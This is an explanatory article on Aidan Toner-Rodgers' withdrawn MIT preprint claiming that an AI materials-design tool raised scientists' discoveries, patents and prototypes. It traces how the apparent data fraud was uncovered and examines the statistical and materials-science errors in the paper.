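# Aidan Toner-Rodgers' preprint on AI and materials discovery: its claims and study design

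## What the preprint was and why it was withdrawn

"Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" is an economics paper that Aidan Toner-Rodgers circulated in late 2024, while he was a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He claimed that a large, unnamed American company had given an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 of its scientists in random order, and that the tool led them to discover 44% more materials, file 39% more patents and build 17% more product prototypes. MIT disowned the paper on 16 May 2025, and arXiv, the public repository that hosted it, withdrew it four days later. None of its figures should count as evidence of how AI affects research.

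The paper was a preprint, meaning that its author made it public before peer review, in which a journal asks outside specialists to judge a manuscript. Economists release preprints because journals can take years to reach a decision. In the meantime, colleagues, reporters and officials cite the preprint, mostly on trust. Peer review might not have helped much here. In *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector from the day of MIT's statement, a materials scientist argues that the most suspect parts of the paper concern materials science and that an economics journal could easily have missed them.

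### What a randomized experiment measures

In the randomized experiment Toner-Rodgers described, every research team eventually received the AI tool, in three waves at different dates, and the teams still waiting served as the comparison group. If teams had chosen for themselves whether to use the tool, the ambitious ones might have signed up first, and they would probably have discovered more than the rest even without it. Random assignment avoids this problem because the groups differ at the start only by chance. If a gap then opens between them that is too wide for chance to explain, the tool is the likely cause.

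Economists judge whether a gap is too wide to put down to chance by using the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate would typically stray through chance alone. In a made-up example, teams with the tool average 12 discoveries a year, teams without it average 10, and the difference of 2 has a standard error of 0.8. The estimate is therefore 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 standard errors from zero. If the tool did nothing, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance a little more than once in 100 tries. The usual threshold is 5 in 100, or about two standard errors from zero, and economists call an estimate beyond it significant at the 5% level. They mark significance in tables with stars, most often one for the 10% level, two for 5% and three for 1%, so this estimate would get two.

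The stars beside an estimate indicate only how unlikely such a result would be by chance. A statistics program assigns them in the same way whether the data are real or invented, so the significance of Toner-Rodgers's results has no bearing on whether the experiment took place. Readers can still make one modest check by dividing each printed estimate by its printed standard error and seeing whether the result matches the stars.

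### From candidate material to prototype

The three headline figures correspond to successive stages of industrial research. Scientists first design candidates, which are compositions or structures they expect to have useful properties. They then choose which ones to make and test, and many fail. In Toner-Rodgers's account, a compound counted as a discovered material once the lab listed it in its internal database as viable for use in products. The company might then file a patent application on it. Some materials went into a prototype, a first working product that is not yet on sale.

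The 17% figure for prototypes was the smallest of the three but arguably the most striking, because it suggested that the extra discoveries were useful. Software can easily generate huge numbers of candidate compounds, but a longer list is worth little if nobody can use them. A patent application costs money and has to describe something new, and a prototype has to work.

### Why economists took notice

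Toner-Rodgers presented his paper as the first causal evidence of how AI affects research inside a real company. Economists are particularly interested in this question because long-run growth depends heavily on new ideas, so a tool that speeds up the search for them could matter more than one that speeds up office work.

Toner-Rodgers also contradicted earlier evidence on which workers benefit most from AI. Lagarde (2025) discussed this in *The transformative power of AI*, a speech she gave as president of the European Central Bank. She said early studies had suggested that AI raises the productivity of lower-skilled workers most, and gave as an example *Generative AI at Work*, a 2023 paper by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. Newer studies of more complex work, she said, found that high performers gained disproportionately and some weaker workers gained nothing. For scientific research, she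 cited Toner-Rodgers. She concluded that inequality in the labor market would probably rise even if AI mostly assists workers and replaces few of them. She also cited two other studies for the newer pattern, one on running a business and one on investing, and these still support her argument without the preprint, though they don't cover scientists.

The Congressional Research Service (2025), which briefs members of the US Congress, gave the preprint similar weight. Its briefing of 27 March compared the materials scientists with customer-service agents whose AI tool had apparently made their job less stressful. Customers swore at the agents less and asked for a manager less often, and the agents were less likely to quit. By contrast, Toner-Rodgers reported a survey in which the scientists were supposedly broadly dissatisfied with their tool despite their higher output.

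Much of the paper's standing came from two senior MIT economists. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel Prize, doubts that AI will do much for productivity and worries that it will widen income inequality. His colleague David Autor is more hopeful about both. In *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive* (Wall Street Journal, 30 December), Lahart (2024) reported that Toner-Rodgers had challenged Acemoglu's pessimism and Autor's optimism, and that both were delighted. "It's fantastic," Acemoglu said. "I was floored," said Autor. Neither changed his mind about AI. The result may well have looked more honest because it suited neither mentor's view.

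*Nature* and *The Atlantic* also covered the preprint, according to Futurism, as did *The Economist*, according to Stanford's list of cases, *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Toner-Rodgers submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field. According to The BS Detector, he wrote on his website that the journal had already invited him to "revise and resubmit". Such an invitation is encouraging, but it means the editors want changes before they decide whether to publish.

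### From first draft to withdrawal

*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, by Dugan and Lahart in the Wall Street Journal (November 2025), is the fullest account of how the paper came about. Toner-Rodgers started at MIT in 2023. Near the end of his first semester, he told friends that a former classmate worked at a large materials company and that he might get data from an AI experiment there. He pitched the idea to Autor the following semester and presented preliminary results on 4 June 2024 to about two dozen students and professors, including Acemoglu.

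Dugan and Lahart also compared two early drafts. In April 2024 Toner-Rodgers wrote that the company's scientists worked in 421 teams; in September he put the number at 221. The share of idea generation he attributed to AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. Honest researchers do revise such numbers, for instance when they change the definition of a team or drop incomplete records, but the number of teams is basic to the study, and a drop of 200 needs an explanation. Asked whether he had seen the April draft, Autor said that he could not comment but called the questions legitimate.

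One version of the paper is dated 6 November 2024. That month Toner-Rodgers presented it at a seminar of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the leading American network of academic economists, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. Lagarde's footnote cites a version dated 27 November. The paper was submitted to arXiv in December, although MIT later said it was posted in November.

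According to The BS Detector, Robert Palgrave, a prominent skeptic of claims about AI and materials discovery, publicly questioned the paper when it first came out, mostly because novelty in materials is so hard to define. The investigation was set off by a query from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. On 5 January 2025 he wrote to Acemoglu and Autor about the paper's "academic integrity". He thought the AI tool seemed too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with as many scientists as the paper described, 3M and Corning, and he could not see why either would keep such a success quiet when, as he told the Journal, "They should be boasting about it."

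The professors began to look into it, but the praise continued. On 10 January, Daniel (2025) wrote in *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, an item on the website of MIT's humanities and social sciences school, that both men had "raved" about the research.

On 31 January, Corning filed a complaint about the domain name corningresearch.com with the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that handles disputes over internet domain names. Whoever controls such a domain can set up web pages and email addresses that appear to belong to the company. According to Dugan and Lahart, WIPO concluded in its written decision that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the name. He never responded to the complaint, and Corning won the transfer of the domain. What he did with the domain is unknown. The BS Detector speculates that he used it to produce emails or documents that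 would convince his advisers, which fits the timing.

In February Acemoglu and Autor took the case to MIT's Committee on Discipline, which reviewed it confidentially. Two former classmates told the Journal that Toner-Rodgers stopped coming to classes around this time. But he presented the paper again on 5 March at a virtual workshop of the Materials Research Society. The congressional briefing and Lagarde's speech on 1 April both took place while MIT was already investigating, which outsiders had no way of knowing.

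### What MIT disclosed and what it withheld

On 16 May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the veracity of the research. Provenance covers where the data came from, including whether they came from any company at all. MIT had directed Toner-Rodgers to ask arXiv to withdraw the preprint. He had not done so, so MIT wrote to arXiv itself and also contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. It added that he was no longer at the university.

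Acemoglu and Autor issued their own statement alongside the university's and repeated its wording about the data. They explained that they were commenting on a paper no journal had published because it was influencing discussions and projections about AI and science. They wrote that its findings "should not be relied on in academic or public discussions of these topics."

MIT withheld the outcome of its review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy. It has never said publicly that Toner-Rodgers invented the data, or which of the allegations it upheld. It came close to stating a finding when it described its request to arXiv as a way to "mitigate the effects of misconduct". But "misconduct" could mean either a forged document or a forged dataset, and the author's own account depends on that distinction.

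Toner-Rodgers gave that account to fellow students in a WhatsApp message in May 2025. According to Dugan and Lahart, he wrote that he did have data from a large materials company, but that the company had wanted to pull out and he had then faked a data-use agreement, the contract that lets a researcher use a firm's records. He called this "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty" and said it would have been better to abandon the paper. He did not return the Journal's calls and messages, and he seems not to have replied publicly since. No new disclosures about the case appear to have been made in 2026.

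Critics infer that there was never an experiment. The BS Detector considers 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning the only plausible hosts, and none of them a good fit for the mix of materials in the paper. Its author asks why a company would run a randomized trial on more than a thousand employees and then hand the results anonymously to a first-year PhD student when it could have published them itself. He also finds the lab too orderly, with hundreds of teams of similar size doing similar work and tracking the same metrics. He admits that he would be embarrassed if the data turned out to come from a real lab. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises some of the same questions and asks why no supervisor was a co-author, but says that nobody yet knew whether the experiment had happened.

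The Journal's later reporting strengthens the critics' case. Corning and 3M both told Dugan and Lahart that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with Toner-Rodgers. Elkan had thought of both companies, and Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the name of one of them. Another company could have run the experiment, and a company might have reasons to deny involvement. But for Toner-Rodgers's account to be true, a real company must have stayed silent through a year of publicity, and he has not publicly named one. Dugan and Lahart write that he appears to have invented the entire study. That is the more likely explanation, though no institution has published a finding that he did.

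## The laboratory, the AI tool and the random assignment

Toner-Rodgers described an experiment in the research laboratory of a large American company that invents materials and builds products from them. He reported following 1,018 scientists in 221 teams from May 2020 to June 2024. MIT has no confidence in the origin of these data, so the laboratory may not exist.

The scientists supposedly worked on four types of material: metals and alloys, ceramics and glasses, polymers (long-chain molecules, such as plastics), and biomaterials, meant for contact with living tissue. Teams averaged 4.6 people. Records for 221 teams over 50 months, the first 24 of them before anyone had the tool, would supply 11,050 monthly observations. Toner-Rodgers left the final month out of his main analysis because, he wrote, the firm reorganized its research teams then.

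The sample runs to the end of June 2024, but Toner-Rodgers first presented results at the start of that month. The company must therefore have kept sending him records after he began presenting them. That is possible, but it leaves less time in which the company could have tried to pull out, as he later told his classmates it had.

### How the tool was supposed to work

According to the preprint, the tool consisted of graph neural networks. A neural network is a program with a very large number of values that training adjusts until the program's outputs fit known examples. A graph neural network treats a material as a set of points (the atoms) with links between neighbors. It gives each atom a list of numbers and updates the list several times using the lists of nearby atoms. Each atom's numbers then reflect its wider surroundings, and the network can use them to estimate a property of the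 whole material, such as its stability.

Inverse design starts from the desired properties and works back to a structure, the reverse of chemists' traditional approach. Dugan and Lahart write that in the preprint's version, scientists specified the characteristics they wanted in a compound, the tool generated recipes, and the scientists picked from them.

The tool produced a recipe by removing noise from a random arrangement of atoms, much as image generators turn random dots into a picture. Engineers train such a model by scrambling known materials in small steps until no order remains, and the network learns to undo each step. It can then start from a random arrangement and remove the noise step by step until a plausible new structure appears.

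*AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026), for example, used MatterGen, a crystal generator from Microsoft. The researchers restricted the model to hafnium, zirconium and oxygen, and asked for structures with an energy about 0.1 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable alternative. They wanted a form whose electric polarization can be switched, which in these oxides typically lies about 0.05 electronvolts per atom above the most stable form. Asking for maximum stability would have excluded that form, so even a good generator needs a user who knows which properties to request.

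Toner-Rodgers described three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns the general features of stable materials from a large collection of known structures. It is then fine-tuned toward particular requirements on a smaller set of materials with measured or calculated properties. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the model using feedback on its own suggestions.

### Whether such a tool could have existed by May 2022

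The first teams supposedly received the tool in May 2022. Charles Elkan suspected that the tool was too good for that date, and the published literature supports his suspicion.

Generative models for crystals existed by then. *Transformer-Enhanced Variational Autoencoder for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2025) lists about ten from 2018 to 2021. Most of the studies it surveys covered only compounds of two or three elements or crystals of simple cubic symmetry. Nearly all the early models used older techniques. Some compressed structures into a short code and decoded new ones from it, and others trained a generator against a second network that learned to tell generated structures from real ones.

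The closest match to the tool in the preprint is CDVAE, which *Crystal Diffusion Variational Autoencoder for Periodic Material Generation* introduced in October 2021. CDVAE generated crystals by removing noise and outperformed earlier methods at optimizing a property, but its developers called it "just a first step towards the grand challenge of material design." According to *Vector Field Oriented Diffusion Model for Crystal Material Generation* (2024), CDVAE applied the noise process to the positions of the atoms but not to the unit cell, the small box of atoms that repeats throughout a crystal. The cell sets the crystal's density and pattern of repetition, which strongly affect its properties.

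A public model with most of the features Toner-Rodgers described arrived only in December 2023, 19 months after the supposed rollout. *MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and Zügner, 2023) presented a model that generated inorganic materials across the periodic table and that users could fine-tune for chemistry, symmetry, and mechanical, electronic or magnetic properties. Its structures were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those of earlier models. For a later version of the paper, the team made one of the generated materials in the laboratory and measured a property within 20% of the target. The company in the preprint would have needed a comparable model, working well enough for hundreds of scientists, about seven months after CDVAE appeared.

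A company could have been ahead of the published research, since it would have had its own test results to train on and the basic method was public. Toner-Rodgers, writing in 2024, might also have described a cruder tool in the vocabulary of newer papers, but a cruder tool would make the large gains he reported harder to believe.

The range of materials is a bigger problem. MatterGen represents a material by the shape of its repeating cell and the positions of the atoms in it. That suits metals and many ceramics, which are crystals. Glass has no repeating cell. Polymers are often tangled or only partly crystalline, and their behavior depends on chain length and processing as well as on which atoms they contain. "Biomaterial" describes a use, so it covers titanium hip joints as well as soft gels.

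The best defense is that the "tool" may have been several models behind one interface, each for a different class of material. This is technically reasonable, since graph neural networks can handle molecules as well as crystals. But it would mean the company had built several leading systems at once, including some for materials where the crystal generators offered little help. It would also make a single average effect for "the tool" hard to interpret, because teams would have received different products.

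### Three waves

Toner-Rodgers wrote that the company assigned teams at random to three waves, about six months apart. The first included 404 scientists, the second 419 and the third 195. The table's dates for the later waves are approximate, counted forward from May 2022.

| Period | Wave 1 (404 scientists) | Wave 2 (419) | Wave 3 (195) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to April 2022 | waiting | waiting | waiting |
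| May to October 2022 | has the tool | waiting | waiting |
| November 2022 to April 2023 | has the tool | has the tool | waiting |
| May 2023 to June 2024 | has the tool | has the tool | has the tool |

Assigning whole teams makes sense, because colleagues who share a project could hardly keep the tool from one another. A staggered start is also a sensible way to introduce new software, because trainers can deal with one group at a time and managers can see whether the tool helps before everyone has it. But assigning teams reduces statistical precision. The experiment has at most 221 independent units, rather than one for each of the 1,018 scientists, so its precision depends more on the number of teams than on the number of scientists. This is one reason the fall in the number of teams between drafts is so troubling.

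### The two regressions

The main regression has the standard form for a staggered rollout:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + δDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

In this equation, i is a team and t is a month. The outcome yᵢₜ is, for example, the number of materials that team i discovered in month t. αᵢ captures everything about the team that stays the same, such as a lasting advantage in talent, and γₜ captures whatever affects all teams equally in a month, such as a holiday or a budget cut. Dᵢₜ equals 1 if the team has the tool that month and 0 if it is still waiting. δ, the number of interest, is the average effect of having the tool. εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

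This static regression gives one average for the whole period after adoption. An event study instead estimates a separate effect for each month before and after a team receives the tool:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + Σ βₖ · 1[t − Eᵢ = k] + εᵢₜ

Eᵢ is the month in which team i received the tool, and k counts months from that date. 1[t − Eᵢ = k] equals 1 when the team is exactly k months from adoption and 0 otherwise. The sum normally leaves out k = −1, the month just before adoption, so each βₖ measures the difference from that month. In a sound experiment, βₖ should be close to zero for earlier months, because the tool cannot have had an effect before it arrived. When every team eventually gets the tool, the researcher has to fix a second coefficient, because the team and month terms can otherwise absorb any straight-line trend in the effects.

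Both equations rest on the assumption that the waves would have developed alike without the tool, which random assignment makes plausible. They also require that teams waiting for the tool do not change their behavior in anticipation, for instance by postponing a hard design problem until it arrives.

The comparison is also valid only if treated teams don't affect the teams still waiting for the tool. Economists call such effects spillovers, and they are easy to imagine in a single laboratory. If treated teams shared good ideas with waiting teams, the comparison group would improve too and the regression would understate the benefit. If treated teams overloaded shared equipment with new candidates to test, waiting teams would fall behind and the regression would overstate the benefit. Random assignment does not prevent either problem.

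### The comparison group that ran out

The table of waves also shows that from about May 2023 no team was still waiting for the tool, so treated teams could be compared directly with not-yet-treated teams for only about 12 of the 50 months. Toner-Rodgers took his headline effects from the last five months of the sample, well after the last teams had received the tool.

If the tool raised every team's output by the same amount, and the full gain had arrived by the start of 2024, all three waves would then be equally far above their old levels. The month term γₜ would absorb the whole gain, because the regression cannot separate the effect of a tool that every team uses from anything else that raises every team's output equally in a given month.

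The regression can still produce an estimate by using data from earlier dates. By February 2024, wave 3 had been using the tool for nine months. Wave 1 reached the same point in February 2023, when wave 3 did not yet have the tool, so wave 1's nine-month effect can be measured directly. If wave 3 gained as much after nine months as wave 1 did, a researcher can subtract that gain from wave 3's output and use the remainder as the missing baseline.

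Later waves may have benefited more from the tool than earlier ones, although random assignment makes equal benefits a reasonable starting assumption. If reinforcement learning improved the model as test results came in, later waves started with a better tool. They could also learn from their colleagues' early mistakes.

In the preprint, the tool's effect on prototypes appeared only after more than a year. By the time wave 1 had used the tool for a year, wave 3 was receiving it, so no untreated teams were left for comparison when prototypes rose. Waves 2 and 3 can stand in for untreated teams only if the tool had no effect on prototypes during the first year of use.

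The assumption is plausible, since a company needs time to turn a new compound into a working product. It is also partly testable, because wave 1's first 12 months can be compared with teams that were still waiting for the tool. But by about November 2023 wave 2 had also had the tool for a year, so the only comparison group left was the 195 scientists of wave 3 (perhaps 42 teams), who reached one year themselves around May 2024. A researcher could honestly have reported a late prototype effect from this design, but only as a much less secure finding than an ordinary experimental result.

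### An error in the balance table

Researchers usually report the groups' pre-experiment characteristics in a table to show that random assignment produced similar groups. The preprint's first table does this, and one of its entries does not follow from the others.

According to the table, 34% of the scientists in wave 1 worked on metals, against 20% in wave 3. To compare such gaps across different characteristics, statisticians often use the normalized difference, which divides the gap by a typical spread within the groups. For two shares p₁ and p₃ it is

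(p₁ − p₃) / √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₃(1 − p₃)] / 2)

With 0.34 and 0.20, the numerator is 0.14 and the denominator about 0.44, which gives a normalized difference of about 0.32. The preprint's table has 0.04, which would require a gap of less than two percentage points. Many researchers treat anything above 0.25 as a warning sign, so the correct figure would have drawn attention to a difference that the printed one made look small. The polymers row has the same problem.

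The imbalance itself is not suspicious. If each team worked on a single material and teams were of similar size, a gap of 14 points would be roughly 1.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8 times in 100, so one among the several characteristics in the table would be unremarkable. But software working from real records should have calculated the right number.

Toner-Rodgers may have carelessly printed the figure for the wrong pair of waves rather than invented it. The BS Detector gives the overall share working on metals as 32%. If that is right, the share in wave 2 must have been about 36%, and the normalized difference between waves 1 and 2 would be roughly 0.04. Such a mistake would still have hidden that wave 3, the group on which the late comparisons depend most, differed from the other two.

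### Whether such a company could exist

Some of the critics' doubts about the company are stronger than others. The BS Detector argues that even the largest industrial laboratories assign only a small fraction of their researchers to discovering materials, so a team of more than a thousand is implausible. Whether it is depends on whom the company counted. The scientists in the preprint also chose, made and tested candidate materials, and many people in an industrial laboratory do that work without calling themselves discoverers. Under a broad definition, a very large firm could have 1,018 such scientists.

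The mix of materials is harder to defend, because few companies do large amounts of research on metals, ceramics, polymers and biomaterials at once. The BS Detector found that the 32% share for metals fit especially poorly with the four companies on its list of possible hosts. However, its author compiled that list with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and it may be missing a diversified manufacturer. The even spread across materials makes the preprint's account less likely but doesn't rule it out.

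Critics also wonder why a company would entrust the results to one inexperienced student. It is not unusual for a company to share its records with economists anonymously. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used data from a firm they did not name for their study of customer-service agents. Companies often want the analysis without the publicity, and a friend at the company can help a student get access. Toner-Rodgers told the Journal in 2024 that he had gone through "the whole nightmarish process of getting the data," and many researchers would describe negotiating with corporate lawyers the same way.

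But that process normally produces contracts, emails and named contacts at the company. A real agreement would have been the easiest way to answer the doubts, but by his own account Toner-Rodgers faked his agreement.

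## The headline results and the measures behind them

The estimates in Toner-Rodgers's tables roughly match his headline gains of 44% for materials, 39% for patents and 17% for prototypes only if he mislabeled the units. Other numbers in the preprint contradict one another, and his formula for a crystal's novelty cannot produce most of the novelty values he reported.

### What the three counts included

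All three counts would have depended on decisions by people at the company to list a compound as viable, file a patent application or build a prototype. Patent applications counted when they were filed, before any examiner had judged whether the material was new.

Managers excited about AI might have listed compounds they would once have rejected, or filed patent applications sooner. Part of any increase in these counts could then come from looser standards.

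According to the preprint, discoveries and patent filings rose five to six months after a team received the tool, and prototypes rose after more than a year. It is a little surprising that filings rose as soon as discoveries did, since lawyers have to draft each application, but a company worried about competitors might file within weeks.

The headline effects come from months when no teams were still working without AI. The Decoder (2025), in *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, nevertheless described the figures as gains over such teams, and most readers probably understood them that way.

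### Rebuilding the percentages

A percentage gain is the estimated increase divided by the usual level. The preprint contains both numbers for each outcome, so anyone can redo the division. The last column of the table shows what the gains would be if the notes under Toner-Rodgers's tables described the units correctly.

| Outcome | Estimated increase | Usual level, per scientist per year | Increase divided by usual level | Headline figure | Gain if the increase is per team per month |
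|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | about 0.20 | about 0.43 | 47% | 44% | 121% |
| Patent filings | about 0.05 | about 0.12 | 42% | 39% | 109% |
| Prototypes | about 0.025 | about 0.15 | 17% | 17% | 43% |

Rounding could explain the small gaps between the rebuilt and headline figures. The units are a bigger problem. The notes describe the outcomes as monthly counts for a whole team. A team of 4.6 people who each discovered 0.43 materials a year would discover about 0.16 a month, so an extra 0.20 a month would more than double its output. Either the notes or the usual levels must be mislabeled. Toner-Rodgers may have converted his counts to yearly rates per scientist and forgotten to change the notes.

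The same numbers suggest that the extra discoveries were less useful than the ordinary ones. The laboratory normally built about 35 prototypes for every 100 materials it discovered, but the tool supposedly added only 12 or 13 for every 100 additional materials. Some of those materials may have been too recent to have reached a prototype. The difference in patenting was much smaller, with about 28 filings per 100 materials normally and 25 per 100 additional materials.

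### Errors in the robustness tables

Economists usually repeat their main analysis with other methods to see whether the result depends on a particular choice of method. Toner-Rodgers put many of these robustness checks in an appendix, and they contain some of the clearest errors in the preprint.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, found that several significance stars did not match the numbers beside them. One estimate, 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105, was marked as significant at the 1% level. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error is 1.86. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a ratio at least that large about 6 times in 100, so the estimate narrowly misses even the 5% level. Another estimate, 0.024 with a standard error of 0.015, was marked as significant at the 5% level. Its ratio is 1.6, and chance would produce one at least that large about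 11 times in 100. Rounding in the reported numbers is too small to explain either mismatch.

Gelman also found mistakes that understated significance. Two estimates were more than ten standard errors from zero but had too few stars for the 1% level. An author trying to exaggerate his results would have no reason to do this. Since software normally assigns the stars, mistakes in both directions suggest that someone typed the stars or the numbers by hand.

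The two understated estimates came from a comparison of methods for analyzing counts. Poisson regression assumes that counts vary about as much as purely random events would. Negative binomial regression allows them to vary more, which suits research, where a team may discover nothing for months and then several materials at once. Both methods estimate effects on a logarithmic scale, and a coefficient β means a percentage change of

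100 × (e^β − 1)

A coefficient of 0.34, for example, means an increase of about 40%.

Converted this way, the preprint's Poisson estimates are increases of about 40% for materials, 36% for patents and 25% for prototypes. The negative binomial estimates are about 10%, 5% and 2%. Toner-Rodgers called the results nearly identical. The two methods usually give similar estimates, so Gelman found the gap suspicious. A company would probably decide differently about a tool that raised discoveries by 10% than about one that raised them by 40%.

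One charitable explanation is that Toner-Rodgers printed the additional number of materials, patents and prototypes in the negative binomial table instead of the coefficients. This fits the result for patents, where an extra 0.05 on a usual level of 0.12 is close to the headline gain, but not for materials, where an extra 0.10 on a usual level of 0.43 is only 23%, about half the headline gain.

The negative binomial standard errors also look too small to be real. When a researcher compares two counts, N₁ and N₀, even purely random variation gives the logarithm of their ratio a standard error of about

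√(1/N₁ + 1/N₀)

At 0.43 materials per scientist per year, 1,018 scientists would have discovered roughly 2,000 materials during the study, including the claimed gains. If half of them came from teams that already had the tool, the standard error would be at least 0.045. For a 10% effect to be more than ten standard errors from zero, the standard error must be below 0.01. Even if 0.43 was really the monthly count for a team, the minimum standard error would be about 0.027, which is still too large. To get below 0.01, discoveries would have to arrive much more regularly than random events, and there would then be little reason to use a negative binomial regression.

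Two other robustness tables share the same standard errors. A standard error depends on the method and how well it fits the data, so separate analyses should rarely match to the last printed digit throughout a table. The author could have copied one table as a template and updated only the estimates, which would be careless and would also mean that he put the second table together by hand.

These errors mean that the robustness checks don't support the main results, even if the experiment happened. But they don't prove that Toner-Rodgers invented the data. Researchers sometimes mistype numbers or paste results into the wrong table, and peer reviewers often catch such mistakes. Gelman admitted that, as a reviewer, he might have pointed out the anomalies, received a corrected version and never suspected anything. He also thought the margins of error in two appendix graphs looked too wide, given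 how closely the points followed the line, but he took this as a sign of poor statistics rather than fraud.

### The quality index

A laboratory could discover more materials by accepting worse ones, so Toner-Rodgers scored how closely each new material matched the properties its designers wanted. He reported that the tool improved overall quality by 9%.

His examples of properties included the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can help carry a current through a material, and the refractive index, which measures how strongly a material bends light. For each property, his formula took the distance between the material's value x and the target x*, squared it, and divided by the standard deviation σ, a measure of how much the property varies between materials:

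(x − x*)² / σ

A larger distance gave a lower quality score. The division is meant to put different properties on a common scale, but that requires dividing by σ². As printed, the formula's result depends on the units used.

Suppose a material has a band gap of 1.2 electronvolts, the target is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The distance is 0.3, so the formula gives 0.3² / 0.5 = 0.18. In thousandths of an electronvolt, the distance is 300 and the standard deviation is 500, so the formula gives 300² / 500 = 180, a penalty a thousand times larger for the same material. In an index that combines several properties, the one with the largest numbers could therefore dominate the others, and changing the units could make a 9% gain much larger or smaller. Dividing by σ² instead would avoid this, because the result is 0.36 in both units.

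The formula also fails when a target is infinite, which the preprint allowed, presumably for properties where a higher value is always better. Every real material is infinitely far from an infinite target, so every material would get a quality score of zero, no matter how good it was.

Both problems could be mistakes in the write-up. A missing exponent is a common typo, and Toner-Rodgers's code might have handled infinite targets separately. If so, the published formula is not the one he used, and readers don't know what the 9% measures.

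Ben Shindel, the materials scientist who writes The BS Detector, objects to the idea of the index. He argues that designers can rarely reduce what they want to a single target value. Some properties also vary so widely that scientists compare them on a logarithmic scale. A good electrical conductor, for example, can carry current trillions of times more easily than an insulator. On an ordinary scale, a few extreme materials would dominate the standard deviation, and the differences among the rest would almost disappear.

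Shindel's more practical objection is that companies often care most about durability, cost and ease of manufacture. A polymer with a perfect refractive index is useless for eyeglasses if it scratches easily or costs too much to make. He doubts that researchers would measure and record these properties consistently for every new material, yet Toner-Rodgers reported statistically significant improvements in every category of quality. A real laboratory might well have good enough records for some materials, but it is hard to believe it would have them for all.

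### How to tell whether a crystal is new

Toner-Rodgers measured the novelty of the materials' structures, the patents and the products, and reported that the tool increased all three. If true, this would answer the common worry that an AI model trained on known materials will mostly produce small variations on them.

To measure structural novelty, he calculated how similar each new material was to existing ones and reported that materials discovered with the tool were less similar. His method started from the distance between each atom and the centroid, the average position of all the atoms. It turned the differences between two materials into a score that could not be negative, and then passed the score s through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve often used to squeeze numbers into the range from 0 to 1:

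1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of zero gives 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and any larger score gives more, so the result can never be below 0.5. Yet the preprint reported that most materials had a similarity of around 0.45.

The values would be possible if Toner-Rodgers had first subtracted the average score, because some scores would then be negative. He could also have rescaled the results afterward to start from zero, but he mentioned neither step. The error affects most of the data behind the result and means the reported similarities did not come from the formula he gave.

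For this method he cited De, Bartók and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing molecules and solids across structural and alchemical space*, but their method works differently. They begin with the surroundings of each atom. Each neighboring atom becomes a small blurred cloud, and the method measures how much the clouds around one atom overlap with those around another, in every possible rotation. It then divides the overlap k̃(X, X′) between the surroundings X and X′ by the overlap of each with itself:

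k(X, X′) = k̃(X, X′) / √(k̃(X, X) × k̃(X′, X′))

Two atoms with identical surroundings score 1. To compare two materials, a researcher can average the scores over all pairs of atoms, match each atom with its best counterpart, or use a compromise between the two.

Distances from a centroid lose most of this information. Four atoms at the corners of a square can be the same distance from their center as four at the corners of a triangular pyramid. Crystals also have no natural center, because they repeat in every direction. A researcher can calculate the centroid of one repeating cell, but another could describe the same crystal with a larger cell and get different distances. De and colleagues addressed this explicitly with an averaged score that does not depend on how many copies of the cell a researcher includes.

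They did use S-shaped curves, which may be where the confusion began, but only after calculating the similarities, to draw maps that place similar materials near each other. Their curve also starts at 0 when two materials are identical, so it avoids the problem of a minimum of 0.5.

Even the correct method would have required decisions that Toner-Rodgers did not report, such as how far around each atom to look. With a radius of 2 angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter), the method mainly compares which atoms are direct neighbors. De and colleagues tested it on clusters of 60 carbon atoms and found that flat flakes and damaged hollow cages had the same basic connections at this radius, despite their very different shapes. At 7 angstroms, the overall shape mattered much more.

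The user also has to decide how similar two chemical elements are. When De and colleagues treated all elements as unrelated in a database of 7,211 small organic molecules, the molecules separated into groups by composition. The separation disappeared when they treated all elements except hydrogen as the same. Whether a material looks new can therefore depend on this choice.

### What materials scientists objected to

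Shindel doubts that an economics student could easily have done such a sophisticated calculation. This argument is fairly weak, because free software can do much of the work and a student can ask for help. His objection to the range of materials is stronger. A new alloy and a new polymer differ from their predecessors in different ways, so he sees no reason why a single similarity scale would suit both. Toner-Rodgers did not explain how he had adjusted for this.

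De and colleagues applied their method to very different systems, including disordered silicon and a small piece of protein, but they analyzed each group separately and adjusted the settings, using a radius of 5 angstroms around each silicon atom and 3.5 angstroms in the protein fragment. They did not claim that a similarity of 0.45 meant the same thing in both. Toner-Rodgers would also have needed the atomic positions for every new material and for the older materials used for comparison. Shindel thinks this would have been extremely difficult with the Materials Project, a public database mainly of inorganic crystals, and such a database would be of little use for polymers.

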